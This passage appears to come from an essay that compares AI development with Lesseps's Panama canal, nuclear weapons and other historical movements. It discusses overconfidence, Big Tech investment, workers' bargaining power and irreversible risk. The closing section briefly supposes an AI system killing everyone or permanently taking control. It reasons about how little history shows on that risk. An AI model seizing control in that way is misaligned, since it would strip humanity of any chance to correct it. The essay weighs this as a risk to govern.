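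The lesson about overconfidence still applies despite AI's successes in mathematics and software, because Lesseps also had a real success, at Suez, before he failed at Panama. Mathematics and software are unusually favourable for AI, as the flat desert at Suez was for a canal, because a computer can check a proof or run a program within minutes. Doctors have to wait for patients to recover or die to find out whether a drug works, and no quick test can show whether a society will cope with mass unemployment. Success in mathematics and software is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about problems like these.

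A working technology can also do more damage than one that nobody ever uses, such as the Technocrats' energy certificates.

### Builders who warn of disaster

Lesseps and the Atomic Energy Commission played down the dangers of their projects, whereas Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. A company that looks for a danger is more likely to find it in time, so this difference weakens any simple comparison with Panama.

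People building a dangerous technology have warned about it before. In June 1945 a group of scientists working on the atomic bomb warned the American government that using it unannounced would start an arms race. Others founded a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, to alert the public. The United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, because each feared falling behind. The atomic scientists had no control over either government, while the heads of AI companies can decide what their own companies do. But they say that rivals leave them little room to slow down, so competition can still override their warnings, as it did with nuclear weapons.

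### Far more private money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, and equals roughly a tenth of yearly US output. Lesseps's Panama company spent about a twentieth of France's yearly output. Relative to national output, the technology companies' commitments are therefore roughly twice as large, a smaller gap than the raw figures suggest.

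The lesson about who decides applies even more strongly to AI. Lesseps had to win over about 100,000 small investors before he could start digging, and he ran out of money when they stopped believing him. The largest technology companies can pay for much of their construction with income from other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, so they can continue for longer despite public doubt. They also have more to lose by stopping. Lesseps refused to change his design for years after the evidence was against it, and a company with decades of leases to pay has a similar reason to hope that its plan will work.

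Opponents have the most influence over things that stay in one place. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found important differences between governing physical and non-physical assets. AI depends on both. Voters can block a data centre, as the people of Point Hope helped to block a harbour, but once someone publishes a trained model, anyone can copy it.

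AI may also weaken the countervailing power that workers have. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the industry's goal of matching people at every mental task favours replacing workers over helping them. If companies reach that goal, many workers could lose their bargaining power when they most need it, though they would still have their votes, as the farmers did in the 1930s. Losing that bargaining power would make Acemoglu and Johnson's warning more urgent but one of their main remedies less reliable.

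### Harm that nobody could undo

The damage from earlier movements was terrible but limited, and people could learn from it, as the Americans did at Panama. If an AI system killed everyone or permanently took control, no one would be able to try again.

History provides very little evidence about how likely that is. Suppose each of the five older movements had carried a 45 per cent risk of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all five would be 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. Five survivals can therefore only just rule out a risk as high as 45 per cent, and they are almost no evidence against a risk of 10 per cent. Even this overstates the evidence, because canals, manifestos and energy certificates could never have ended civilisation. The historical record is also subject to selection bias, since nobody would be left to study a movement that had destroyed humanity.

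Because AI might cause permanent harm, history is a weaker guide to the size of the danger, and there is more reason to ask who is allowed to take the risk. Survivors of earlier disasters could sue, vote or abolish the agency responsible, though they often gained little by it. Extinction would leave no survivors, so any check on the people who risk it would have to work beforehand.
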